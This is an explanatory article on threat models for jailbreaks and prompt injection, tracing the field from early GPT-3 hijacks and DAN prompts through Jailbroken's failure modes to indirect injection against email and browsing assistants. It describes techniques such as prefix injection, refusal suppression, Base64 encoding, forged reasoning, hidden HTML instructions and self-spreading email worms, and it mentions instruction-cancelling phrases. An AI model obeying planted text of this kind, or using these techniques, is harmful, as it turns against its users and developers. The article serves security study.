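# Prompt injection and jailbreak threat models: from single prompts to iterative attacks

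## What are jailbreaks and prompt injections, and what does a threat model specify?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its developer trains it to refuse certain requests, and other companies build products on top of it, such as chatbots, search tools, and assistants that read and answer email. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are attacks on these systems that work mostly through the text the model reads. A jailbreak gets a model to produce content or give help that its developer forbade. A prompt injection gets a model to follow instructions in text that has no authority over it, such as a sentence hidden in a web page. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022 for a trick that Riley Goodside had been demonstrating publicly.

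How dangerous a jailbreak or prompt injection is depends a good deal on who carries it out. An attacker who can make a hundred attempts, or practise on a copy of the product, poses a greater threat than one who can send only one message and knows nothing about the defences. A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, controls, knows and can observe, and what resources they have.

### One sequence of tokens

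The question a person types into an application is only part of what the model reads. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey that builds a taxonomy of injections, divides the input into three parts: a system prompt, with the developer's standing instructions; the user's message; and data, which may be retrieved documents, web pages, results from tools or stored memories. The application joins all three into one sequence of tokens. The model should follow the system prompt and the user, and treat the data as material to work on.

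Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, his collected posts on the subject, illustrates the problem with a translation app. The developer writes a one-sentence instruction to translate from English into French, and the app adds the user's text after it. A user asks the model to skip the translation and write a Spanish poem about a pirate, and gets the poem. The app combines the text as designed, but both instructions reach the model as plain English, and only the model's training determines which one it follows.

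Database programmers had met this fault decades earlier. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field, and a vulnerable program pastes them into its own query. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, draws the same comparison in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, noting that applications do not give the model data and instructions in separate channels. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but language models have no second input for the data.

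Modern models receive text inside role markers that label it as system prompt, user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning, and developers train the models to give each role the appropriate weight. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether a model's internal representations follow these labels. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activations while it processed identical text under different markers, so the probes could learn only what the markers changed. Then they took a short conversation about gardening, removed its markers and put the whole conversation inside user markers. The probes still classified passages in the style of the model's reasoning as its own reasoning, with an average probability of 85%, compared with 2% for user text. This token-by-token case study covers only gpt-oss-20b, but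 they report that style also outweighs the markers in the other models they probed.

This matters in practice because an attacker can write in any style, even though they cannot write the markers. The same paper examined 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a language model that calls tools and acts over several steps) leak data. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the probes showed the least confusion about the source of the planted text, and 70% of the time when they showed the most.

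*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes the result as a "confused deputy", an old security term for a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. The model resolves conflicting instructions using learned heuristics, with no hard barrier to back them up. This failure can happen even without an attacker. Willison describes a documentation chatbot that began answering as a witty gerbil because its search had retrieved a page of release notes containing an example prompt that asked for one.

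### The two definitions and the dispute over them

One way to distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections is by who attacks whom. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak as the user working against the intent of the model's designer, and a prompt injection as a bad actor pulling the system away from the intent of its user. Jailbreaks usually produce content that is dangerous to the public, while injections harm particular users, for example by leaking their files, deleting their data or sending emails in their name. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also treats the user as the typical jailbreaker, and describes injection as arising from the combination of trusted and untrusted content.

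Nasr and colleagues' version leaves a gap. A customer who talks a shop's support bot into recommending a competitor has broken the shop's rules, but the model's designer may not care and no user is harmed. Damianakis and Psounis count this as an injection because they define injection by its mechanism, in which the attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or a user. They define a jailbreak by its goal and its target, the model's own safety training. A single message can therefore satisfy both definitions, and "neither contains the other". Their example of a pure jailbreak is a role-playing plea to a model with no system prompt, so there is no instruction to override.

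A prompt injection is direct if the attacker types it into the application, and indirect if the attacker plants it in a web page, email, file or tool result that the model later reads.

The same survey ranks sources of text by authority. The trainer's hard rules have the most, followed by the platform's system prompt, the developer's system prompt, and the user's message. Web pages, documents and tool outputs have none. A jailbreak targets the trainer's rules, while an injection lets text with less authority override a higher-ranked instruction below those rules. Damianakis and Psounis compiled the ranking from several vendors' documents, which disagree in places, and they do not offer it as a standard.

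In a March 2024 post, Willison argued for keeping the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" separate. By his test, an attack counts as prompt injection only if someone has combined trusted and untrusted text. He wanted the distinction because the usual result of a jailbreak is an embarrassing screenshot, while the damage from an injection grows with what the application can access. This was a judgement about the models of early 2024, and the part about jailbreaks will become outdated sooner than the part about injections. He also had buyers of detection tools in mind. A detector trained on jailbreaks may catch a sly request for a napalm recipe but miss an email that asks an assistant to forward the latest sales figures, because nothing in the email is forbidden in itself. He concedes that the two categories overlap a lot. Many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the system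 prompt, so an injection that overrides the prompt can also be a jailbreak.

His argument has persuaded others. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* describes a change of mind that followed a discussion between Willison, Goodside and the researcher Kai Greshake.

The official lists have not settled on his usage. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, treated jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in its 2025 list, according to Pillar Security's *the terminology problem causing security teams real risks*. OWASP's new edition, published in August 2026, again ranks prompt injection first, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported. Pillar Security attributes the same classification to ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the research organisation MITRE, but that seems to be an overstatement.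 MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* is a separate entry with its own definition, and it includes jailbreaks achieved by altering the model's weights rather than by prompting. The two entries do overlap, because MITRE's category of direct injection includes users who misuse a model to generate harmful content.

NIST uses a third arrangement, grouping all attacks that the primary user makes through the input as "direct prompting attacks". Within this group, jailbreaks are meant to get around restrictions on output, while direct prompt injections involve user instructions that come after higher-trust instructions such as a system prompt. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats injection and jailbreaking as successive steps of one intrusion. Injection gets the attacker's text into the model's context, and jailbreaking then bypasses the model's constraints.

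None of these schemes is wrong, and one is unlikely to become the standard. The label is also less informative than people hope, since "prompt injection" covers both a customer teasing a support bot and a thief stealing every email in a mailbox.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model first specifies the attacker's goal. NIST lists four: disrupting a service, making it work against its purpose, extracting private information, and enabling misuse that the owner has restricted. The model also specifies the channel, which is where the attacker can put text. An attacker with query access types into the system, while one with what NIST calls resource control can alter a document or web page that the system will read.

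The attacker's knowledge of the application can include its system prompt, its tools and the user's current task. Assumptions about this knowledge differ even between papers by the same authors. In their survey, Damianakis and Psounis assume the attacker knows the type of application, such as a chatbot or an agent, but not the wording of its system prompt. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), which presents an automated attack, assumes the attacker also knows the user's exact task, but still not the system prompt.

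A threat model also specifies feedback, meaning what the attacker gets back after each attempt. AUTOPI's attacker gets a lot: a yes or no on whether the attack worked, and a transcript with the agent's tool calls, the tools' outputs and the visible replies. The attacker's budget is measured in turns and attempts, which people easily confuse. A turn is one message and its reply, while an attempt is one complete try, after which the target (the model or agent under attack, with any defences around it) starts afresh. The budget also includes computing power.

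Finally, a threat model specifies what the attacker knows about the defence. AUTOPI's attacker is not told which defences are in place. Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker knows the defence, following an old rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. They also give the attacker ample computing power, because they are testing whether a defence can be broken at all. Damianakis and Psounis describe their own setting as deliberately permissive. Real attackers rarely know the deployment they face, and each failed attempt risks discovery, so the resulting figures do not estimate real-world danger.

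Researchers often compress part of all this into a level of access to the model. Nasr and colleagues use three:

- White-box: the attacker has the model's weights, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output.
- Black-box with token probabilities: the attacker can only send inputs, but gets back the scores that the model assigned to possible outputs. A refusal that was nearly a yes then looks different from a flat no.
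- Black-box with text only: the attacker sees the finished reply and nothing else, as an ordinary user does.

White-box access also makes it practical to run many attempts. GCG, a gradient-based attack from 2023, uses 256,000 queries to tune a 20-token suffix (500 steps of 512 queries each). That is too many to enter by hand in a chat window, but someone who has downloaded a model can run them on rented hardware. NIST notes that some attacks found this way transfer to closed models.

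Access to the model differs from feedback from the victim. An attacker can have all the weights of an assistant's underlying model and still never learn what the assistant did with an email.

### Iterative, multi-turn and adaptive

The terms "iterative", "multi-turn" and "adaptive" describe how an attacker uses the budget. An iterative attack uses the results of earlier attempts to choose the next one. A multi-turn attack spreads over several messages of one conversation. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence in place. An attack can have any one of these properties without the others, though writers sometimes use the terms interchangeably.

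Suppose a user sends a forbidden request, gets a refusal, rewords the request in a new chat, and does this forty times. The attack is iterative, even though each attempt is a single message and the user doesn't know or care what the defence is.

Another user writes five messages in advance, each a little closer to the forbidden subject, and sends them in order in one conversation, regardless of the replies. This attack is multi-turn, but it is a single attempt, so no result from an earlier attempt could guide it.

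An adaptive attack might target a defence called prompt sandwiching, in which the application repeats the user's request after any outside text so that the model still follows it. An attacker who has read about this defence might send a single email that presents the planted task as a step the user's request requires. Nasr and colleagues used automated search to find that this framing gets past the defence, so their attack was iterative as well as adaptive. Attacks are usually both, which helps explain why people conflate the terms. Willison's summary of their paper, for example, describes adaptive attacks as ones that may iterate many times.

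Iterative and adaptive attacks partly overlap. An attacker who rewords a prompt enough times against a defended target will fit the attack to the defence, even without knowing what the defence is. But a generic search used unchanged on every target is still a weaker test of a defence than a search redesigned around that defence.

An attack with none of the three properties can also be effective. Ye and colleagues used a language model to write fake reasoning that imitated the target model's, appended it to a harmful request and sent the result as a single message, without retrying. On six OpenAI models from 2025, bare requests and ordinary jailbreaks succeeded 0 to 4% of the time. The fake reasoning succeeded more than 80% of the time on three of the models and 17 to 52% of the time on the other three, which were from the GPT-5 family.

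### Four attackers and one email assistant

Willison's favourite hypothetical target is a personal assistant that can search, read and send its owner's email. Four attackers might target this same assistant.

| Attacker | Channel | What the attacker sees | Attempts against the victim's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Its own user, with one message | Chat box | The reply | 1 |
| (b) A stranger who sends one email | Inbox | Nothing, unless the attack works | 1 |
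| (c) Its own user, with a hundred tries | Chat box | Every reply | 100 |
| (d) A stranger who rehearses on a copy | Inbox | Everything on the copy, nothing on the victim's side | 1 |

The user in (a) might attempt a jailbreak to get a phishing letter that the developer has forbidden, or a direct injection to get the text of the system prompt. If the assistant refuses, the attack ends.

The stranger in (b) wants the sales figures and has to guess almost everything. The owner may never ask for anything that makes the assistant open the email. A filter may remove the email first, or the assistant may read it and ignore its instructions. The stranger can't tell these outcomes apart, and so learns nothing from a failure.

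In (c) the person and the channel are the same as in (a), but the user can now learn from each refusal. An attack can succeed even after the assistant has refused ninety-nine messages. However, a hundred strange requests from one account leave a trail, which exposes the user to detection. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its security chief described systems for quickly identifying attack campaigns, and Willison thought this was a real advantage of a centrally run service.

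The stranger in (d) opens a test account with the same product, sends emails to it, watches what the assistant does and revises the attack until it works reliably, then sends one email to the victim. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Crafting* covers this kind of preparation, in which the adversary uses knowledge of the target to write a prompt and may iterate until it works consistently. The victim's logs look identical in (b) and (d), with one email each, and a limit on attempts per account would not stop the stranger from testing beforehand. The attack can still fail if the victim's account differs from the test account, such as by having different emails in the inbox, a different request from the owner or a filter that the stranger never encountered. AUTOPI, whose attacker knows the user's task and gets a report after every try, comes close to measuring (d) with a test account that almost perfectly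 matches the victim's.

### Success rates and judges

Experimenters summarise an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of tries in which the attacker reaches the goal. Some papers count each attempt as a try, while others count each scenario, a test case that pairs a legitimate task or setting with an attacker's goal. ASR@k is the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds at least once within k attempts.

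Attack success rate (ASR) can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured per attempt or per scenario. If an attacker makes ten attempts at each of twenty scenarios and ten of the two hundred attempts succeed, the ASR per attempt is 5%. ASR@10, the share of scenarios in which at least one of the ten attempts succeeds, is 50% if the successes fell in ten different scenarios, but only 5% if they all fell in the same one.

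AUTOPI, by Damianakis and Psounis, cites a test of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash against an adaptive attacker. The model withstood attack in 60% of tool-use scenarios at 150 attempts, so ASR@150 was 40%. It withstood attack in only 36% of the same scenarios when the attacker could use just one technique, planting text formatted to look like another turn of the conversation. The narrower attacker did better, so the general search had evidently not fully exploited that technique. An ASR therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model.

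Each attempt also needs a judge, which may be a program, a model or a person, to decide whether it succeeded. Theft by an agent is fairly easy to judge. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues counted a success when the agent uploaded a secret file to a remote server, which a program can check. It is more a matter of opinion whether a reply to a forbidden question is harmful or only sounds compliant, and researchers often leave that decision to another language model. A lenient judge inflates the measured success rate. An attack optimised against a judge may also end up fooling the judge without compromising the target, which is why Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand.

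*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recorded attack results together with the target model, the judge, the attacker's access and the attempt budget. When a study omitted those details, the survey left out the number and reported only a narrower claim in words.

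## What could the first attackers do with a single prompt?

Between 2022 and mid-2023, most people who wrote about these attacks assumed the attacker was a user who types one message by hand into an ordinary application. This user can't see the model's weights and needs no skill beyond writing plain English. The message is supposed to work for anyone who copies it, so one inventive person can equip thousands of others. Attacks that plant instructions for someone else's assistant to read came a little later.

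### The first report and the name

Jon Cefalu of the AI security company Preamble reported to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 that an instruction in the input text could make GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, abandon a classification task. OpenAI confirmed receipt within thirty minutes, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Preamble kept the report private until late September, when Cefalu announced it in a comment on Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022) because the attack was already in the news and in use.

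Preamble also funded a short paper, *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (2022), for which Branch, Cefalu and colleagues wrote 40 prompts that told a model to ignore its instructions and give an item a false label. They give no success rate for GPT-3, only one screenshot in which the false label was nearly 14 percentage points more likely than the true one. The success rates for three older and much smaller models were 42.5% for BERT and 67.5% for both RoBERTa and ALBERT.

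Those rates are weaker evidence than they look. BERT and its relatives fill in missing words and had not been trained to follow instructions, so the false label may have changed their answers just by appearing in the text. The labellers also seem to have checked whether the answer changed, which isn't quite the same as checking whether the model followed the instruction.

Preamble still claims to have discovered prompt injection, most recently in *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025). The claim seems fair, because *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, December 2022) had already credited Cefalu with the first report to OpenAI and Riley Goodside with the first public demonstration.

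Goodside's demonstration used a prompt that asked GPT-3 to translate a text into French. The text told the model to ignore those directions and output a taunt, and the model did. Goodside then rewrote the developer's half of the prompt to warn that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model. The taunt came out again. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, gave the trick its name on 12 September, and his post also records what happened to the first attempts at a fix:

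- Goodside suggested putting the user's text inside quotation marks in a fixed data format. Brian Mastenbrook wrote a text that appeared to close the quotation itself, supplied a fake finished translation, and then gave a new direction.
- Others suggested asking a second model whether an injection had taken place. Marco Buono wrote a text that also addressed the detector and told it to report nothing, and it reported nothing.
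- Willison himself wanted an interface with separate slots for instructions and data. Niel Thiart pointed out that one of OpenAI's editing models already had two slots, and that it still obeyed instructions placed in the data slot.

These attacks were all single messages, but Mastenbrook and Buono each wrote theirs to get past a specific defence, so adaptive attacks are as old as the term "prompt injection". Four days after naming the problem, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to prevent SQL injection but had no reliable solution for prompt injection.

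The public joined in on 15 September. A recruitment startup, remoteli.io, had released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any tweet about remote work. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 352* records that users redirected it to repeat or generate any phrase they liked. One user got it to recite its instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work, and another got it to threaten the president. The Decoder pointed out that the trick took no programming knowledge and was easy to copy. Twitter made copying even easier because every successful attack appeared publicly next to the message that caused it.

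### Hijacking the task and leaking the prompt

Perez and Ribeiro (2022) named the two aims of the bot's attackers in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. Goal hijacking makes the application print a string the attacker chose instead of doing its job, and prompt leaking makes it print the developer's instructions. A leaked prompt may be a trade secret, and it helps the attacker write the next message.

"Ignore Previous Prompt" tested attacks on 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page. The attacks were built from interchangeable parts: a phrase that cancels the instructions, a row of characters that marks a break in the text, and a string the model should print. A program can judge whether a hijack worked by checking for the string. On text-davinci-002, the newest GPT-3 model tested, the best standard hijack succeeded in 58.6% of attempts, and the best leak, which makes the model reveal its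 instructions, succeeded in 23.6%.

The differences between prompt variations are more informative than the headline rates. The hijack succeeded 43.6% of the time without a row of characters and 58.6% with a row of ten. It succeeded 70% of the time when the target string was harmless and 49.3% when it was violent. The leak was even more sensitive to wording. Asking the model to print its instructions worked 2.9% of the time. Asking it to spell-check them raised that to 12.1%, and adding the word "instead" nearly doubled the rate. No theory of language models would have predicted the effect of that word, so it could only be found by testing.

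Text-davinci-002 was also the most vulnerable of the five models. The other four ranged from 13.8% to 30.5%, but not in order of size, so the five data points only loosely support the claim that more capable models are more vulnerable. A more likely explanation is that models that follow instructions better also follow an attacker's instructions better.

Perez and Ribeiro described their attacker as "low-aptitude, but sufficiently ill-intentioned". That is accurate for whoever sends the finished message.

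### Do Anything Now

OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests, and after it launched at the end of November 2022, users began to share prompts meant to get around that training. These prompts are jailbreaks, unlike Goodside's trick. The best-known group of them asks ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", who is free of ChatGPT's rules.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had posted on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. The posters had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. These averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times as long as ordinary prompts, and often combined several techniques. They came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared a jailbreak only once. Another 28 accounts shared jailbreaks over more than 100 days and curated nine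 prompts each on average.

Shen and colleagues tested the prompts by combining them with questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited and sending the results to six models. Five of the prompts reached an attack success rate of 0.95 on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. A high average rate doesn't necessarily mean serious harm, however. The rates across the six models were highest for political lobbying (0.855) and legal opinions (0.794), and a model that gives a legal opinion may break a usage policy without doing anyone much harm.

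They also found that copying a prompt had become unreliable within a year, though copying one and lightly editing it still worked. On the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the prompts had a success rate below 0.1, which suggested that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. The most effective prompts still averaged 0.477. Changing 5% of their words raised the rate to 0.778, and changing 10%, a few dozen words in a prompt of average length, raised it to 0.857.

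### Two ways for safety training to fail

By early 2023, hundreds of jailbreaks were circulating, but there was little explanation of why they worked. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes, and most later work still starts from them.

They call the first one competing objectives. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests, and a prompt can set the first two against the third. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to reveal the murderer in a certain detective novel. A user asks it to begin its answer with a cheerful promise to name the murderer and then continue. The opening seems harmless, so the model writes it. People who write such a promise seldom break it in the next sentence, so a refusal would now be an implausible continuation, and the model names the murderer. Wei and colleagues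 call this prefix injection. In a related attack, refusal suppression, the user forbids the words and phrases that refusals normally contain. The DAN prompts combine both ideas, with a long list of rules for playing the character and a fixed label that must begin every answer.

The second cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model has abilities that its safety training didn't cover. The same user might use Morse code to ask about the murderer. If the model learned Morse from the web but learned to refuse only requests written in ordinary prose, it may read the question and answer it. The main example in *Jailbroken* is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits.

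To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues attacked GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo with 30 methods, including controls. Their attacker can use only the chat window, and can't change the system prompt or the message history. They used 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming (attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses), so the developers had already trained against requests like these. Wei and colleagues labelled every reply by hand, and counted an on-topic answer as a success whether or not it was correct. The table gives the share of the 32 requests on which each attack succeeded.

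| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the bare request) | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
| Prefix injection with a neutral greeting as the prefix | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| Refusal suppression with the rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 request and Base64 reply | 34% | 38% |
| Base64 request, ordinary reply | 9% | 0% |
| Most popular role-play prompt from a sharing site | 75% | 0% |
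| Six techniques combined | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

The two weakened versions are the most direct evidence for competing objectives. If any added instruction could distract the model, a neutral greeting should work as well as an eager promise, but it didn't. However, the test used only 32 requests. On GPT-4, the promise succeeded on seven and the greeting on two, and prefix injection alone never worked on Claude.

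The Base64 results are harder to interpret. Encoding only the request is the purest test of mismatched generalisation, and it succeeded on three requests with GPT-4 and none with Claude. The attack became strong only when the reply was also in Base64. Wei and colleagues infer that whether a model refuses depends partly on what it has already written, which prefix injection also exploits. So the two causes probably overlap.

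The combinations are the most worrying result, since simple techniques can be stacked in many ways. They also worked on another 317 requests, written by GPT-4, that both models refused when asked directly. Wei and colleagues looked at these requests only after collecting the data. The six-part combination succeeded on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude.

Every role-play attack tested on Claude in 2023 failed, apparently because Anthropic had trained the model against harmful role play. The training had a drawback, since Claude also refused a harmless request framed as role play. Other attacks still got Claude to comply with each of the 32 harmful requests.

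The bottom row, which Wei and colleagues call an adaptive attack, is a fixed list of 28 prompts that does not adjust to a defence. The attack counts as a success if any of the prompts works, so the result is close to an ASR@28. Their written threat model, however, lets the attacker choose each prompt based on earlier replies. So even in 2023, researchers measured single messages more for convenience than because they believed attackers were limited to one.

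"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" concludes that larger models and more data will not fix competing objectives or mismatched generalisation. Competing objectives come from what developers train a model to do, whatever its size. Mismatched generalisation may get worse with size, because safety training has to cover every new ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from the Base64 attack only because it couldn't read Base64. The paper also argues that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter can't flag a message it can't decode.

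The argument is more persuasive about filters than about training. A developer can add Base64 to the safety data, and the claim then holds only if there is always another gap. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their support for both causes is indirect, because they had no access to the training of GPT-4 or Claude. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) nevertheless starts from mismatched generalisation and tests whether techniques that a model resists individually can succeed in combination.

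### The tries behind a single message

Two public games from 2023 show how people arrive at messages like these. In the HackAPrompt competition, more than 2,800 people tried to make language models print a fixed taunt despite increasingly strict prompts. They submitted over 600,000 attempts, an average of more than 200 each. In Tensor Trust, players wrote a prompt to protect an imaginary bank account and tried to get past other players' prompts. The first data release contained about 126,000 attacks and 46,000 defences.

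Many winning attacks in both games relied on quirks that players could only have found by experimenting, which the final message alone doesn't show. ChatGPT tended to spoil the HackAPrompt taunt by adding its own remarks, so some players padded their message until the model had only enough room left to print the phrase. Tensor Trust players found that one rare token made GPT-3.5 stop following the defender's instructions, and many later attacks used it.

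The same is true outside the games. The role-play prompt in the table came from Jailbreakchat, a website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked, and Wei and colleagues took the top-voted ones. The 28 persistent accounts in Shen's study refined their prompts for months. A published jailbreak has usually come out of long trial and error by many people, and nobody recorded most of their failures. An attacker who sends one message is therefore relying on earlier, unseen iteration, often by other people. A threat model that allows a single attempt fairly describes the person who pastes the prompt, but it leaves out nearly all the work that went into the prompt.

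*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) describes a study of how 92 people of varied expertise wrote jailbreaks. The study led to a prototype that generates jailbreaks automatically.

### From shared prompts to test sets

Prompts that anyone can copy are also convenient for testing. Wei and colleagues ran the most popular prompts from Jailbreakchat against new models, and Shen and colleagues released their collection for others to use. Garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses, includes the PromptInject attacks of Perez and Ribeiro as a probe. According to its documentation, the matching detector looks for the exact string that the attack tries to inject. Such a test is easy to run and repeat, and it lets a developer check that a known weakness is still fixed. But developers can also train against public prompts, so a good score may reflect little more than that training.

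Current models seem to resist the old prompts. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, from 2026, describes how individual jailbreaks become less effective as vendors update their models and filters, while the underlying weakness remains. Measurements by Ye and colleagues also suggest this, although they did not retest the 2023 collections. Ordinary jailbreaks almost always failed on OpenAI's 2025 models, but forged reasoning, which was not in any of the old lists, often worked.

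## What changed when the attacker was no longer the user?

The people who taunted the remoteli.io bot wrote to it directly. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat and similar products began reading web pages and documents for their users, which let outsiders get their own text into the model's input. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection, in which an innocent user's request leads the model to read an attacker's text.

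### How planted text reaches the model

An attacker can leave text on a web page, in a social media post or in a code package and wait for a model to retrieve it. The attacker can also send the text directly by email to an inbox that an assistant reads. Attackers can also trick users into delivering the text, for instance by adding an instruction to a passage that people copy from a website and paste into a chatbot.

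Attackers can hide injected instructions from the user. An instruction in an HTML comment doesn't appear in the browser, but a model that reads the page's source still receives it. Greshake and colleagues also hid instructions in Base64, and showed that a short instruction could make a model fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

They attacked mock applications that they had built on OpenAI models, with tools for search, email and memory, and they attacked Bing Chat itself. Microsoft's Edge browser had a sidebar in which Bing Chat could read the open page, so they put their instructions in HTML files on their own computer, where no other user would run into them. Their list of harms has six categories, and they demonstrated each one:

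- Information gathering: Bing Chat asked the user friendly questions to learn their real name, then offered a link with a code made from the name.
- Fraud: Bing Chat told the user they had won a gift card and had to verify their account to claim it.
- Malware: Bing Chat recommended malicious links, and a mock email assistant forwarded the planted instruction to the user's contacts, as a computer worm would.
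- Intrusion: one mock assistant fetched new orders from the attacker's server. Another saved the instruction in its long-term memory and obeyed it again in a later session.
- Manipulated content: Bing Chat denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize.
- Loss of availability: Bing Chat worked on pointless background tasks until it timed out.

These demonstrations show that the attacks were possible, but they don't include success rates. Greshake and colleagues thought rates would be hard to measure in a live conversation, where the result depends on what the user says next. But they report that their instructions often worked on the first try, and they left their spelling mistakes in to show how little skill was needed. The attack on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, was much less reliable and worked far less well inside larger programs.

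Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed in a jailbreak, but its filters did not block the same kind of text when it came from a web page.

### What the attacker loses and gains

The user is now the victim, and the attacker has lost most of a jailbreaker's advantages. An attacker who plants text can't choose the user's request and usually doesn't know what it will be. As *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) points out, the attacker also can't control whether or when an agent reads the text. In the simplest case, the attacker writes the text once and never sees a reply.

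The attacker also needs somewhere to write. Few people can edit a shared note, so a product review, which anyone can post, is easier to use. When the security company Gray Swan tested a new model for the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it used only places that any outsider could reasonably reach and that could hold text of any length.

The attacker can now use the victim's permissions. Suppose a web page tells an assistant to forward the user's latest invoice to a stranger. If the assistant can only summarise pages, the worst result is a strange summary, but if it can read and send email, it might forward the invoice. The worm in Greshake and colleagues' demonstration needed permission to read messages, look up contacts and send mail.

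The attacker can also write a single message and leave the model to adapt the conversation to the victim's answers. The text used in the name-collecting attack contained instructions for Bing Chat to persuade the user without raising suspicion, but didn't specify a technique or topic. In one test session, a researcher playing the user asked about the weather and mentioned being a journalist. Bing Chat asked whether they wrote under their own name, and later offered a link to an exclusive community for like-minded writers.

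### The formal picture

Damianakis and Psounis build on earlier formulations and write the model's context as C = (s, u, d), where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is a set of data segments. In an indirect injection, the attacker places text x inside one segment, dᵢ, but can't change s or u. The attack succeeds if the model treats x as an instruction and responds in a way that violates the intent of s or u.

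An earlier and simpler version comes from Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*. Their application has a target task, made of an instruction s₁ and some data x₁. It joins the two and sends them to the model f, which returns f(s₁ + x₁). The attacker has an injected task, with its own instruction s₂ and data x₂. An attack is a function A that mixes the injected task into the data:

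x′ = A(x₁, s₂, x₂)

The application then returns f(s₁ + x′), and the attack succeeds if the model carries out the injected task instead of the target task. In the running example, a hiring manager asks a model whether an applicant has three years' experience with a programming tool. The applicant has added an instruction to answer yes, in white text on the résumé's white background.

Each kind of attack is then a different choice of A. Liu and colleagues compared five attacks using seven ordinary language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation. Each task served as both target and injected task, which made 49 pairings. The scores below show how well GPT-4 performed the injected task, averaged over the pairings, where 1 is perfect.

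| Attack | What the attacker adds before the injected task | Score on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Nothing | 0.62 |
| Escape characters | A line break or similar character | 0.66 |
| Context ignoring | A phrase that cancels earlier instructions | 0.65 |
| Fake completion | A false answer to the target task, as if it were finished | 0.70 |
| Combined | All of the above | about 0.75 |

GPT-4 averaged only about 0.76 on the same tasks when asked directly. The combined attack therefore got GPT-4 to do them nearly as well as it would for a legitimate user. Even the naive attack, which uses no trick, reached about four-fifths of the direct score.

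This attacker knows that the application uses a language model, but not which one or what its instruction is, and cannot query it. The test setup still favored the attacker, because Liu and colleagues sent GPT-4 the target instruction as a system prompt and the data as a user message, and developers train chat models to do what user messages ask. This may account for some of the compliance with injected instructions that they measured.

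The words "instead of" in the definition also fit agents poorly, because an agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's. This suits an attacker who wants to go unnoticed by the user.

### Why models take data for orders

Separating instructions from data is a more basic ability than resisting an attack, and it can be measured without an attacker. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, imagine a model g with one input for instructions and another for data. They take a task s, some data d and a short extra request x, called the probe, and compare what the model does when the probe is in one input or the other:

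separation(g) = the average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

D is any measure of how much two output distributions differ. A model that only concatenates its inputs behaves the same way in both cases, so it scores zero.

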